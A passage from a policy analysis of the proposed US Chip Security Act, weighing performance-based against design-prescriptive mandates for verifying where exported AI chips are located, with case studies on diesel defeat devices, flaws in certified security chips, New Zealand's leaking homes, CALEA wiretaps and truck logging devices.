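The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies such as Nvidia and AMD, opposes the Act. Its president, John Neuffer, wrote in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This is a reasonable objection to a design-prescriptive mandate, but it has much less force against the June amendment, which would accept audits and inventories, since these are neither new nor on the chip.

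Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster isn't a neutral witness, and the account rests on him alone, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes.

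But other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to critics, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on the H100. The reply also objects that trade groups oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it.

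Nvidia's confidence and the association's doubts may both be justified. Nvidia can probably time a reply from a Blackwell chip with software it already has, but a smaller company's accelerator may not be able to sign its replies. A rule requiring every vendor to use pings could therefore be feasible for Nvidia, the dominant vendor, but not for some of its competitors. Such a rule could even strengthen Nvidia's position, so its competitors have more reason than Nvidia to want a choice of mechanism.

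Flexibility does less to answer objections about customers' trust. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, accepted that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to pursue location verification. But he argued that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled, and that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. Under a performance-based mandate, a buyer who disliked tracking software could choose inspections instead. That might help a little, but the buyer would still have to prove the chips' location to satisfy Washington, and Flynn thinks this requirement would put buyers off. He would rather give BIS more money and staff.

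The objections from cybersecurity specialists depend more on the mechanism. Besides the shared-flaw and Clipper arguments, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that verification would need additional components, use more power and slow the chips down. It also expects old chips to keep their vulnerabilities after regulators update the rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping-based verification needs only a software update and would run separately from a customer's computations, much as temperature monitoring does. That seems to answer the point about components, and a short exchange once a week should use very little power. The reply is less convincing on vulnerabilities, because any program that sends data from a customer's servers to an outside company gives attackers another target, and somebody has to keep updating it for as long as the chip is in use. Under a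 performance-based mandate, a defence contractor worried about such software could rely on audits instead.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main example of a mechanism that a vendor chose for itself. It became public in December 2025 through a Reuters report, which The Star carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. An official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

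Nvidia presented the software differently to its customers. Its blog announcement described an optional service for spotting power surges, overheating and failing parts across a fleet of GPUs, and did not mention smuggling. It also said that Nvidia's GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia may have chosen this emphasis because of China, where the cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about backdoors and where President Trump had just said it could sell the H200.

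The general release followed in May 2026, about five months after the announcement. According to Nvidia, a small program called an agent runs on each server and streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The readings cover power, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory errors and the links between chips. The agent can't change anything on the server, and customers can read its source code. The service also uses attestation to check each supported GPU's identity and firmware, daily or on request.

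Nvidia has published much less about how the tool establishes location. Neither the release post nor the version notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* gives an accuracy figure or the number of landmark servers, or indicates whether the GPU signs the timed reply. Version 1.5 added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature, which would help in an audit because a customer couldn't alter a report undetected. But the signed data could still be false. For chips without attestation, they come from an agent on the customer's own server, and a dishonest customer could modify that agent.

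Nvidia was also reluctant to connect the tool with smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. It sent a statement calling the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of that computing power.

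Customers did not have to use the tool at first, so TechSpot doubted that it would have much effect. Nvidia tightened its policy in November 2026. Early that month, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. It would also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

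The requirement would cover a cloud company like Megaspeed, but not universities or the front company in the Supermicro case unless they also counted as neoclouds. Nvidia says the tool now monitors 100,000 GPUs, which is about a fifth of the number of chips Epoch thinks smugglers moved into China in two years. A law could extend the duty to every exported chip. A vendor has little reason to do this alone, because a customer who resents being tracked can buy from a competitor.

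Fleet Intelligence nevertheless supports part of the economic argument. Nvidia put location verification into a product that customers want for other reasons, so customers benefit from installing it. A regulator writing a rule to require a specific circuit would probably not have thought of this combination. AMD doesn't appear to have announced a comparable service, although its MI350 chips can prove their identity. If Commerce prescribed Nvidia's approach, AMD would have to build a similar service or depend on its main competitor's.

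### Would vendors just do the minimum?

The main objection to free choice is that vendors will choose the cheapest mechanism Commerce accepts, whether or not it would stop a smuggler. A vendor earns the same from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Malaysia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A vendor with this incentive would prefer a pre-announced annual inventory to random inspections, since the inventory costs less and annoys fewer customers.

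Choosing a cheaper mechanism can change what a company verifies. Infineon, for example, rejected location tracking as too expensive and relied instead on a secret key that it puts in each chip at the factory. A customer can use the key to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody tampered with it on the way. This was a sensible choice for a $2 microcontroller, but the key verifies a chip's origin rather than its location. If a mandate for AI chips defined the required result loosely enough, a vendor might offer proof of origin as proof of location.

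Defenders of flexibility can reply that a performance standard is supposed to make firms look for the cheapest acceptable method. Vendors shouldn't have to spend more if a cheap method gives the required assurance, and Commerce should raise the standard if a poor method qualifies. Vendors would still have an incentive to economise if the rule prescribed a circuit, because they could build it as cheaply as the rule allowed.

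The earlier example supports this reply. Suppose Commerce decided that quarterly inspections left smugglers too much time and required unannounced monthly ones instead. The smaller vendor's bill would rise from $160,000 to $480,000 a year, still less than a quarter of what timed replies would cost it. The change would remove the weak option and keep most of the saving. But Commerce can do this only for weaknesses it can detect, and counting inspections is much easier than finding out how well a vendor has protected a secret key.

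## How can a vendor's mechanism pass its test and still be weak?

A location mechanism can pass the Commerce Department's test and still fail to catch smugglers. The vendor may have designed the product specifically to pass the test, the chip may have a security flaw that the test doesn't cover, or each company involved may expect another to take responsibility for the result. All three problems have occurred in other industries.

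### Diesel engines built for the laboratory

To meet the US limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, an engine must pass a laboratory test set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By the 1990s, truck engines had computers that could change the timing of fuel injection while the engine ran. Late injection produces less nitrogen oxide but burns more fuel. *EPA's Regulation of Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) describes how manufacturers programmed engines to inject late under test conditions and earlier during long, steady highway driving. The tractor maker John Deere tested two of these engines and found that the switch to earlier injection improved fuel economy by 16%.

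According to EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement*, seven diesel engine manufacturers settled with the government in 1998 after selling 1.3 million engines with *defeat devices*, which let the engines pass the emissions test but turned off their emission controls on the highway. The engines emitted up to three times as much nitrogen oxide as they should have. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the excess at over a million tons and says it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The penalties came to $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine, although the companies also agreed to spend much more on cleaner engines and other projects.

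Volkswagen did much the same thing a decade later. Its software detected when a car was being tested and ran the full emissions controls only then, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxide. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States and was not caught for nearly seven years. EPA's own test did not expose the deception. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) credits the discovery to a small non-profit group, which paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

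A performance standard lets firms choose their methods, which encourages them to find ones that pass the test but defeat its purpose, as Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Law of the Test* (2017). It can be hard to say which of those methods are illegal. The truck-engine makers replied that EPA's limits applied only under test conditions, and that EPA had known about their software for years. Morriss and colleagues largely support the second claim. Mercedes-Benz, for example, had shown EPA officials data on a competitor's engine in June 1991, though EPA denied knowing of the problem before 1997. In 1972, EPA had recognised that even a carburettor responds to driving conditions, and concluded that a device was illegal if the maker intended it to "beat the test".

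An English judge made a similar distinction in July 2026, in a case about claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. Both sides agreed that the emission limits did not apply outside the official test, according to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The judge held that a defeat device must sense the test and have the purpose of making the controls work better during it, so worse performance on the road was not enough. She found prohibited devices in three of 20 sample vehicles, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, remarked that some manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them carte blanche as long as they passed the test.

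A chip rule could avoid much of this argument by requiring the mechanism to work in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory, and by letting Commerce check chips in the field. EPA took similar steps after 1998. The settlements added a test at 13 steady combinations of speed and load, closer to highway driving, and a looser limit across a wide range of conditions. eCFR's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2005), a federal regulation, also requires manufacturers to test engines already in service or risk losing their certificates.

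### Nvidia's A800

Nvidia complied with an export-control threshold without deceiving anyone. The October 2022 controls covered chips that could perform at least 600 trillion simple calculations a second and communicate with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The communication threshold was meant to single out chips for large data centres, where many processors work together, according to *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022). Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. Within weeks, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported on a new version, the A800. It communicated at 400 gigabytes a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, but calculated as fast as the A100.

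Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Unlike Volkswagen's software, the chip performed the same way in use as on paper. The weakness was in the rule. CSET reports that BIS came to believe such chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and a year later BIS dropped the communication figure. The new rule relied on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, and on performance density, which divides that total by the chip's area. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, explained that the density measure was meant to stop buyers from assembling many smaller chips to get the same power.

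In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese also distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", and sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a firm meeting a standard in the way that suits it best. A regulator can punish a firm that cheats, but if a firm lawfully redesigns its product to pass, the regulator can only rewrite the rule, which leaves the products already sold in place.

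A vendor could pass a location test with a weak mechanism either lawfully or by cheating. Suppose a rule required 99.9% of a chip's replies to arrive in time. A vendor could lawfully meet it with software that sends no reply when the network is slow, because missing replies wouldn't count as late. A dishonest vendor could write firmware that recognised the testing laboratory's challenges and used the chip's protected key only for those, while a faster and less secure program answered everyone else. Commerce could prevent the lawful workaround by counting missing replies as failures. To catch the cheating, it would have to send challenges that the firmware couldn't distinguish from ordinary checks.

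A poorly chosen test can also miss a weakness by accident, leaving both the vendor and the regulator unaware of it. The first US test for air bags used only dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it killed children and smaller adults in minor crashes. If Commerce tested location checks only in large, well-connected data centres, it might not learn how they work at a small site with one slow connection.

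### Flaws in certified security hardware

A test of whether a chip answers correctly can't show whether its key is safe. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University found that software from the chipmaker Infineon had been generating weak keys. Its shortcut for choosing secret numbers left a pattern that made it far easier to calculate the secret half of a key from the public half. The keys still produced valid signatures, so a functional test would not have detected the flaw.

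Infineon's chips held certificates under the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment and under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories examine security products. The flaw had been present in certified products since at least 2012. It affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards and security chips in several brands of laptop.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, found a different flaw in Infineon's software, which leaked information about the secret key while signing. An attacker needed specialised equipment and physical possession of the device, as a chip smuggler would have. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations. The affected products included the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in securely, and others built on Infineon's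 security chips, though nobody has published a total.

The October 2025 findings are more relevant to AI chips. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix studied confidential computing, the protection for cloud customers' data described earlier. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors. They also broke AMD's equivalent protection, and used the stolen keys to undermine the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs, which depends partly on the processor beside them. The keys came from the processors, not the GPUs, but most AI chips need that neighbouring processor to run a timed location check, so the finding matters for location too.

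Customers trusted these processors widely, but Intel and AMD had never promised that they would resist this kind of attack. Both companies exclude physical tampering with a server's memory from what the protection covers. Intel had used the vulnerable type of memory encryption in its server processors since 2021, and the findings applied to both companies' recent server ranges, though again without a count of machines. A cloud customer can perhaps accept the exclusion because a reputable cloud company guards its buildings, but an export regulator can't, since the person in the building may be the smuggler. Before relying on any certificate, Commerce would have to check which attackers the laboratory considered.

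### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect in January 1993. Builders could use new methods if they showed that the result met the code. Owners could choose their local council or a private certifier to approve the work, and the law did not require inspections during construction (May 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*).

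From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. They had no eaves, smooth outer walls over timber frames, and often no gap behind the walls to let water drain. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and that wind drove rain into cracks and joints, where it stayed and rotted the frames. A 2009 estimate put the number of leaking homes between 22,000 and 89,000, with a central figure of 42,000 and a repair bill of NZ$11.3 billion. Some later figures are much higher. AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* refers to a NZ$47 billion crisis.

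Almost everyone who might have caught the problem could leave it to someone else. Private certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the councils could judge the new wall systems. Developers could choose a lenient district or certifier, which led to what May calls a race to the bottom. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the council was. By the time owners sued, many builders had gone out of business. New Zealand law let an owner recover the whole cost from any party at fault, and the council, which could raise taxes, was often the only one left that could pay.

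The performance-based code doesn't deserve all the blame. May points out that similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules. He thinks the same problems would probably have arisen under New Zealand's old rules, but that officials would have dealt with them sooner. Layton adds that the NZ$11.3 billion is the repair bill, not the net cost of changing the code, because some houses would have leaked anyway and cheaper building methods had benefits. He doesn't rule out that the change was worthwhile overall. The stronger lesson is that a performance rule needs competent people to check the result and someone who must pay when it is bad.

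Responsibility for an exported chip could be just as divided. If a chip in China passed its checks, the vendor could blame the laboratory that approved the mechanism, the laboratory could blame Commerce's test manual, and the reseller might no longer exist. Unless the rule assigned responsibility in advance, Commerce would probably pursue whichever company was easiest to find, usually the vendor.

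### What a passed test shows

The statistics that work for accidental faults don't carry over to security, because an adversary looks for weaknesses to exploit. Accidental hazards such as rain occur regardless of where the weaknesses are.

Suppose a laboratory checks chips 3,000 times, under conditions chosen at random, and gets no wrong answers. It can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 correct answers in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is useful evidence about errors caused by congestion and faulty cables but not about cheating, so the error rate for smuggled chips could still be 100%.

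More testing of the same kind doesn't help much. About 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's signing software, presumably because the laboratories were looking for similar, known attacks. A certificate therefore shows only that particular testers, with limited time and money, tried particular attacks and failed. It also becomes less reassuring with age, because someone may find a new way to extract a key, whereas a measurement that a landmark server is 300 km from the Chinese border will still be right in ten years.

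Both kinds of mandate have this problem. If Commerce had ordered every vendor to use Infineon's software, inspectors would have confirmed that it was present and unaltered, and the keys would have been just as weak. The Clipper chip also failed in a part the government had specified itself. A design-prescriptive mandate makes it easier to check what a vendor has built, but passing the inspection is no better evidence that the design resists attack.

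### Remedies

The most direct remedy is adversarial testing, in which Commerce pays a skilled team to try to defeat the mechanism. Independent researchers should be able to try as well, since outsiders found all the hardware flaws described above and also exposed Volkswagen. AI chips are expensive and researchers will destroy some of them, so Commerce could perhaps lend out chips it has seized from smugglers. Commerce should also repeat the tests regularly and let certificates expire, because a hired team might have a few weeks with a chip, while a smuggling network could spend years on it.

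Who chooses the tester can affect how strict the test is. New Zealand's private building certifiers were formally independent of the builders, but owners and developers could choose their certifier, which gave certifiers a reason to be lenient. Laboratories would have a similar reason if chip vendors could choose and pay them. Commerce could avoid this by charging vendors a fee and assigning the laboratory itself.

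Letting vendors verify their own products is riskier still. EPA certifies engines largely on test results that the manufacturers submit, and makers of electronic logs for truck drivers certify their own devices. In a complaint filed alongside a settlement, EPA (2026) alleges that the truck maker Hino regularly altered its engine test results for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway engines. After its emissions scandal, Volkswagen had to separate the staff who test its cars from the staff who design them and accept an independent auditor, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*.

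For location checks, the equivalent would be CSET's proposal to have a third party run the landmark servers, which Nvidia runs itself for Fleet Intelligence. Even an independent operator, though, couldn't tell a genuine reply from one signed with a stolen key, so this remedy protects against a dishonest or lenient vendor but not against a weak chip.

Liability could give vendors a reason to build stronger chips, if the penalties were large enough. Volkswagen's civil penalty was $1.45 billion, or nearly $2,500 a car, and buying back and repairing cars cost it much more. The truck-engine makers' penalty was $64 an engine, which would be trivial for an AI chip. However, a vendor that faced a heavy penalty for any flaw might avoid looking for flaws or hide the ones it found. It would be better to penalise false test results, concealment and slow repairs, and to be more lenient about flaws that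 the vendor reports promptly.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* would make each party liable only for its own share of the damage, because the present system has put too much of the burden on councils. On its own, this change would leave owners unpaid when a builder disappears, so the bill also requires warranties for new homes and major renovations worth over NZ$100,000, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*. Commerce could similarly make resellers post a bond before they receive chips. A reseller that vanished would at least lose its bond, though a smuggler who expected a large enough profit would treat that loss as a cost.

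Mandatory patching would fix some flaws after researchers find them. Estonia suspended the certificates on its affected identity cards in November 2017 and let holders replace their keys with a different type, often over the internet. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so the only complete fix for owners of affected YubiKeys was a new device. AI chips can receive firmware updates, but a smuggler would not want to install one that closed a useful gap. The verifier would therefore have to stop accepting replies from old firmware after a deadline, such as 60 days. Some honest owners would miss the deadline and fail their checks.

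An update doesn't help once someone has copied a key built permanently into the chip at the factory. The verifier can only stop trusting that key, and the owner then needs another way to prove where the chip is. If the leak could have affected every chip of a popular model, thousands of honest owners would need inspections at once, so a rule should specify beforehand who would carry them out.

### Separate and shared failures

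A single flaw in a common design would affect every vendor, as opponents of such a design stress, but separate designs give smugglers more chances to find a weak one. Suppose six vendors have equal market shares, and any mechanism has a 10% chance of being seriously broken in a given year.

| | Six separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one vendor's chips are exposed | 47% | 10% |
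| Chance that every vendor's chips are exposed | One in a million | 10% |
| Average share of all chips exposed | 10% | 10% |

The average damage is the same in both cases. If smugglers will take any vendor's chips, the top row matters most, and separate designs are much worse because smugglers can concentrate on whichever one breaks. If they want only the leading vendor's chips, the risk is 10% either way. Separate designs are better at preventing a total failure, which would matter a lot if Commerce had no other way to check chips.

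The figures are calculated as if separate designs fail independently, but in practice they often don't. Several laptop brands had Infineon's weak keys because they had bought the same component. Chip vendors that choose their own mechanisms might likewise buy from the same few suppliers of security processors. Nvidia's dominance also makes the difference between the two columns smaller than it would be if vendors had equal market shares.

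The chance of a break might also differ. A shared design would attract more researchers, and if their work cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the average damage would halve. But it would also attract more attackers, because one successful attack would work on every vendor's chips, so the risk could rise instead. A shared design would be easier to repair, since one team could write the fix and every vendor could adapt it, whereas a small vendor with its own broken mechanism might lack the staff to repair it quickly. Until the fix arrived, though, Commerce could not trust any vendor's timed checks and would have to rely on inspections everywhere.

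## How did each kind of mandate work for wiretap access and truck logs?

Regulators have tried both kinds of mandate on equipment whose makers or users were reluctant to cooperate. In 1994 Congress ordered American phone companies to make wiretaps possible on their networks but barred law enforcement from designing the equipment. For the devices that record truck drivers' hours, the United States listed the functions it wanted and let makers certify their own devices, while the European Union prescribed the device in detail.

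### Wiretaps without a prescribed design

Police with a court order could once tap a phone by attaching clips to a line at the local exchange. Digital switches (the machines that connect calls), call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder. The FBI gave Congress 183 examples of technology hindering authorised surveillance, as Judge Tatel (2000) recounted in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

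The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) lists results that a phone company must be able to achieve, without specifying any circuit, message format or error rate. The list is now in the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*. A company must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls for the government to intercept, and to supply the accompanying data, such as the number dialled. It must be able to deliver both to a site away from its own premises. It must do all this unobtrusively and without exposing anyone else's calls.

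CALEA also gives law enforcement no authority to require "any specific design" of equipment, or to stop a company from adopting a new service. The Chip Security Act's June 2026 amendment is much narrower, because it excludes only a few designs, such as kill switches, from the mandate.

A company required only to make wiretaps possible can't easily tell when it has done enough. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* and the sections after it therefore include a safe harbour. A company that follows a published standard from an industry body counts as compliant, though it may also meet the requirements in some other way. If no standard exists, the duty still applies. Anyone who considers a standard deficient, including the FBI, can ask the FCC to set a better one. The FCC must use cost-effective methods, protect privacy and keep down the cost to residential customers.

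### The fight over the standard

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998) describes how the industry wrote its standard. A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association started work in early 1995, and the FBI sent it a proposed interface in 1996. In 1997 all the participants, including law enforcement agencies, voted on a draft. The agencies unanimously opposed it, and it failed. The subcommittee made some of the changes the FBI wanted and held a second vote, this time open only to members of the industry bodies. No law enforcement agency was a member, and the new draft passed unanimously. The industry published it in December 1997 as J-STD-025.

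J-STD-025 left out nine functions that the FBI wanted, which became known as the "punch list". They included a message whenever someone joined or left a conference call, any digits a suspect dialled after the call connected, and a regular message confirming that the tap was still working. In March 1998 the FBI and the Justice Department asked the FCC to add all nine. That month the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, complained that the standard already went too far, partly because it gave police the location of the mast a mobile phone was using.

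The FCC kept the location function and, in August 1999, added six of the nine items in whole or in part. Industry and privacy groups sued, and a year later the appeals court struck down the four additions they had challenged. Judge Tatel wrote that Congress had given industry "the first crack" at the standard, so the FCC had to identify its deficiencies before changing it. The FCC had not justified the cost. Software suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the basic standard and another $414 million from the punch list, an increase of over 45%, which the FCC had called "not so exorbitant". When the judges asked whether 90% would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer supposed it was "a line-drawing exercise". The FCC also had not explained how it would protect privacy, although digits dialled during a call can include bank account numbers.

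The court decided only that the FCC had failed to justify requiring these functions, which left open whether CALEA covered them. In April 2002 the FCC found in its *Order on Remand* that CALEA required all four. Companies had until the end of June to provide them, about five years after the FBI had first voted against the draft.

A similar lawsuit over chips would be less likely to succeed, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual form of court review. But Commerce could easily be outvoted in a standards body, as the FBI was. If a chip law made an industry standard a safe harbour, Nvidia, AMD and their customers could approve a standard that left out whatever they found inconvenient, and Commerce would have to prove the standard inadequate before changing it.

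### Compliance after ten years

By 2006 the government had spent over $450 million on software for phone companies. The FBI estimated that only 10 to 20% of landline switches were compliant, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). For mobile switches installed since the start of 1995, the figure was about 90%. Almost 90% of wiretaps were by then on mobile systems, which reduced the practical harm from low landline compliance.

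The auditors mainly blamed the delays on standards and the litigation, but their interviews suggest money was just as important. CALEA treated equipment installed before 1995 as compliant unless the government paid to upgrade it. Five landline companies said all their newer switches complied, but only 39% of the older ones did. One company had upgraded none of its 1,900 older switches. Companies that had not finished the work said they were waiting for the FBI to reimburse them.

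Extensions caused further delay. In 2000, about 1,400 companies applied for two-year extensions, and some 400 were still applying in 2004. The FBI supported these requests if a company supplied a schedule that put the most important switches first. SBC said in its application that wiretap software from Siemens was not ready for its network. It argued that forcing SBC to accept the software would amount to the government dictating its network design, which CALEA forbids. A vendor could make the same argument under any chip law that copied CALEA's wording.

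CALEA didn't require companies to report whether they complied, so the FBI and the FCC had only estimates. A voluntary FBI survey in December 2005 covered 3,858 switches, about a fifth of the national total. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reported that 1,530 of them could not produce a compliant wiretap. On 1,210 of those, the company had installed and activated the software but had not trained its staff to use it or otherwise made it available. Most of these failures therefore had little to do with whether the law prescribed a design. A chip's location function could fail in the same way if a data centre never set up the software properly.

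The FBI also tested wiretap functions for newer services, such as internet calls, at 12 companies between 2005 and 2007. The auditors reviewed 50 defects from four tests. Twenty-six of the defects would have left the police with incomplete data. One system could start a wiretap only if the suspect's modem and computer were already on. The FBI could run these tests only with companies that agreed to them.

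A design-prescriptive mandate might have let the FBI impose its 1996 interface and save several years. But phone companies would have had to build functions whose cost and effect on privacy nobody had properly examined. Some of the delay came from making the FBI and the FCC justify what they wanted, which seems a reasonable use of time.

### Neglected security

CALEA addresses security only briefly. It requires that a wiretap inside a phone company's premises be possible only with both legal authorisation and the action of an employee. Susan Landau, a cybersecurity researcher, met with FCC officials in 2011 to ask whether the agency checked how an attacker might misuse the wiretap function. Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, recalls that the officials eventually replied, "Oh my God, we never thought about this."

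Manufacturers had to submit phone switches to the NSA for testing if they wanted the Defense Department to use them, and several large ones did. Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Landau that the agency found "security problems with every switch that NSA tested". Landau doesn't give the number of switches or describe the problems. Schneier's *The Problems with CALEA-II* extends the finding to every phone switch sold to the Defense Department, but George spoke only about those the NSA tested. Landau's account is second-hand, but it is still worrying because the manufacturers knew that a capable agency would examine their products.

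According to Landau, a later edition of the standard, J-STD-025A, did not require authentication for access to the channels that carried intercepted calls and call data. Companies could comply in other ways, but the safe harbour gave them good reason to follow the standard. A performance-based mandate can therefore lead to a common interface, and to the same flaw in every product that follows it, without the government prescribing a design.

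Attackers have used wiretap functions against the people those functions were supposed to protect. In Greece, intruders put rogue software on a phone switch with a built-in wiretap interface and listened to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. The interface followed a European specification modelled on CALEA's requirements.

Reports emerged in September 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. Landau thinks the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, because the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have reached systems that handled wiretap requests. But the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the break-ins to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable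 weaknesses. Both explanations may be right, since poor general security could have let the hackers in and CALEA could have given them something especially valuable to steal.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Compliance would probably have meant basic steps such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. In November, after a change of administration, the FCC withdrew the ruling, calling its reading of the law unlawful and preferring voluntary commitments and narrower rules. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, responded that the Salt Typhoon hacks had shown how little incentive companies had to fix such weaknesses.

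The FCC was still reversing itself on this question 31 years after Congress passed CALEA. The Chip Security Act could lead to a similar dispute, because the June amendment excludes mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity but does not require anyone to test for this.

### Truck logs in America and Europe

Truck drivers and their employers can earn more by exceeding the legal limits on driving time, so they have a reason to defeat the device that records it. Truck logs are therefore a closer comparison for chip smuggling than wiretaps are, because phone companies usually had no wish to deceive the police.

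Since December 2017 most long-haul drivers in the United States have had to use an *electronic logging device*, or ELD, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the functional specifications. The device must record the truck's position at least once an hour during driving, accurate to within half a mile, and produce its records in a standard file. Makers can otherwise design it as they like. Many sell a small plug-in unit with a phone app.

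The European equivalent, the *smart tachograph*, is a unit in the dashboard that exchanges encrypted data with a sealed sensor on the gearbox. Each driver has a personal smart card, and transport companies, workshops and police have their own types of card. The EU's 2016 technical regulation is about 500 pages long and covers the sensor, the cards, the cryptography and even the layout of the printouts. A manufacturer needs three certificates before a national authority can approve its tachograph. One shows that the device performs its functions, and another shows that a security laboratory has examined it. For the third, the EU's Joint Research Centre checks that the device works with other approved equipment, such as the cards.

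| | US electronic logging device | EU smart tachograph |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule fixes | Functions, accuracy and data file | Functions, accuracy, data, sensor, cards, cryptography and installation |
| Who certifies it | The maker | Independent bodies, then a national authority |
| Choice of products | Many hundreds of registered devices | Devices from a handful of makers |
| Usual cost to a truck owner | Cheap hardware and a monthly fee | Roughly €1,000 or more for a replacement, with installation |

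The EU's detailed approach has made changes slow and expensive. The second version of the smart tachograph was meant to use signals from Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, that are authenticated to make them harder to fake. The EU required this version in new trucks from August 2023, but Galileo's authentication service did not start until July 2025, so the EU had to allow transitional devices in the meantime. It also ordered replacements for older tachographs in trucks that cross borders. If such a truck was registered just before August 2023 with the first version, as the law then required, its owner had to buy another device within about two years.

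Chip regulators could repeat this mistake by prescribing a mechanism that relies on something outside the chip. If a rule required that, by a certain date, chips send timed replies to landmark servers in Vietnam, but nobody had built the servers, vendors could not comply.

### How an officer reads the record

An American officer who stops a truck asks the driver to send the records from its electronic logging device (ELD). Some devices can send them by web service or email, and others by USB stick or Bluetooth. Government software on the officer's computer opens the file and marks possible violations. If the transfer fails, the officer can read the device's screen or a printout.

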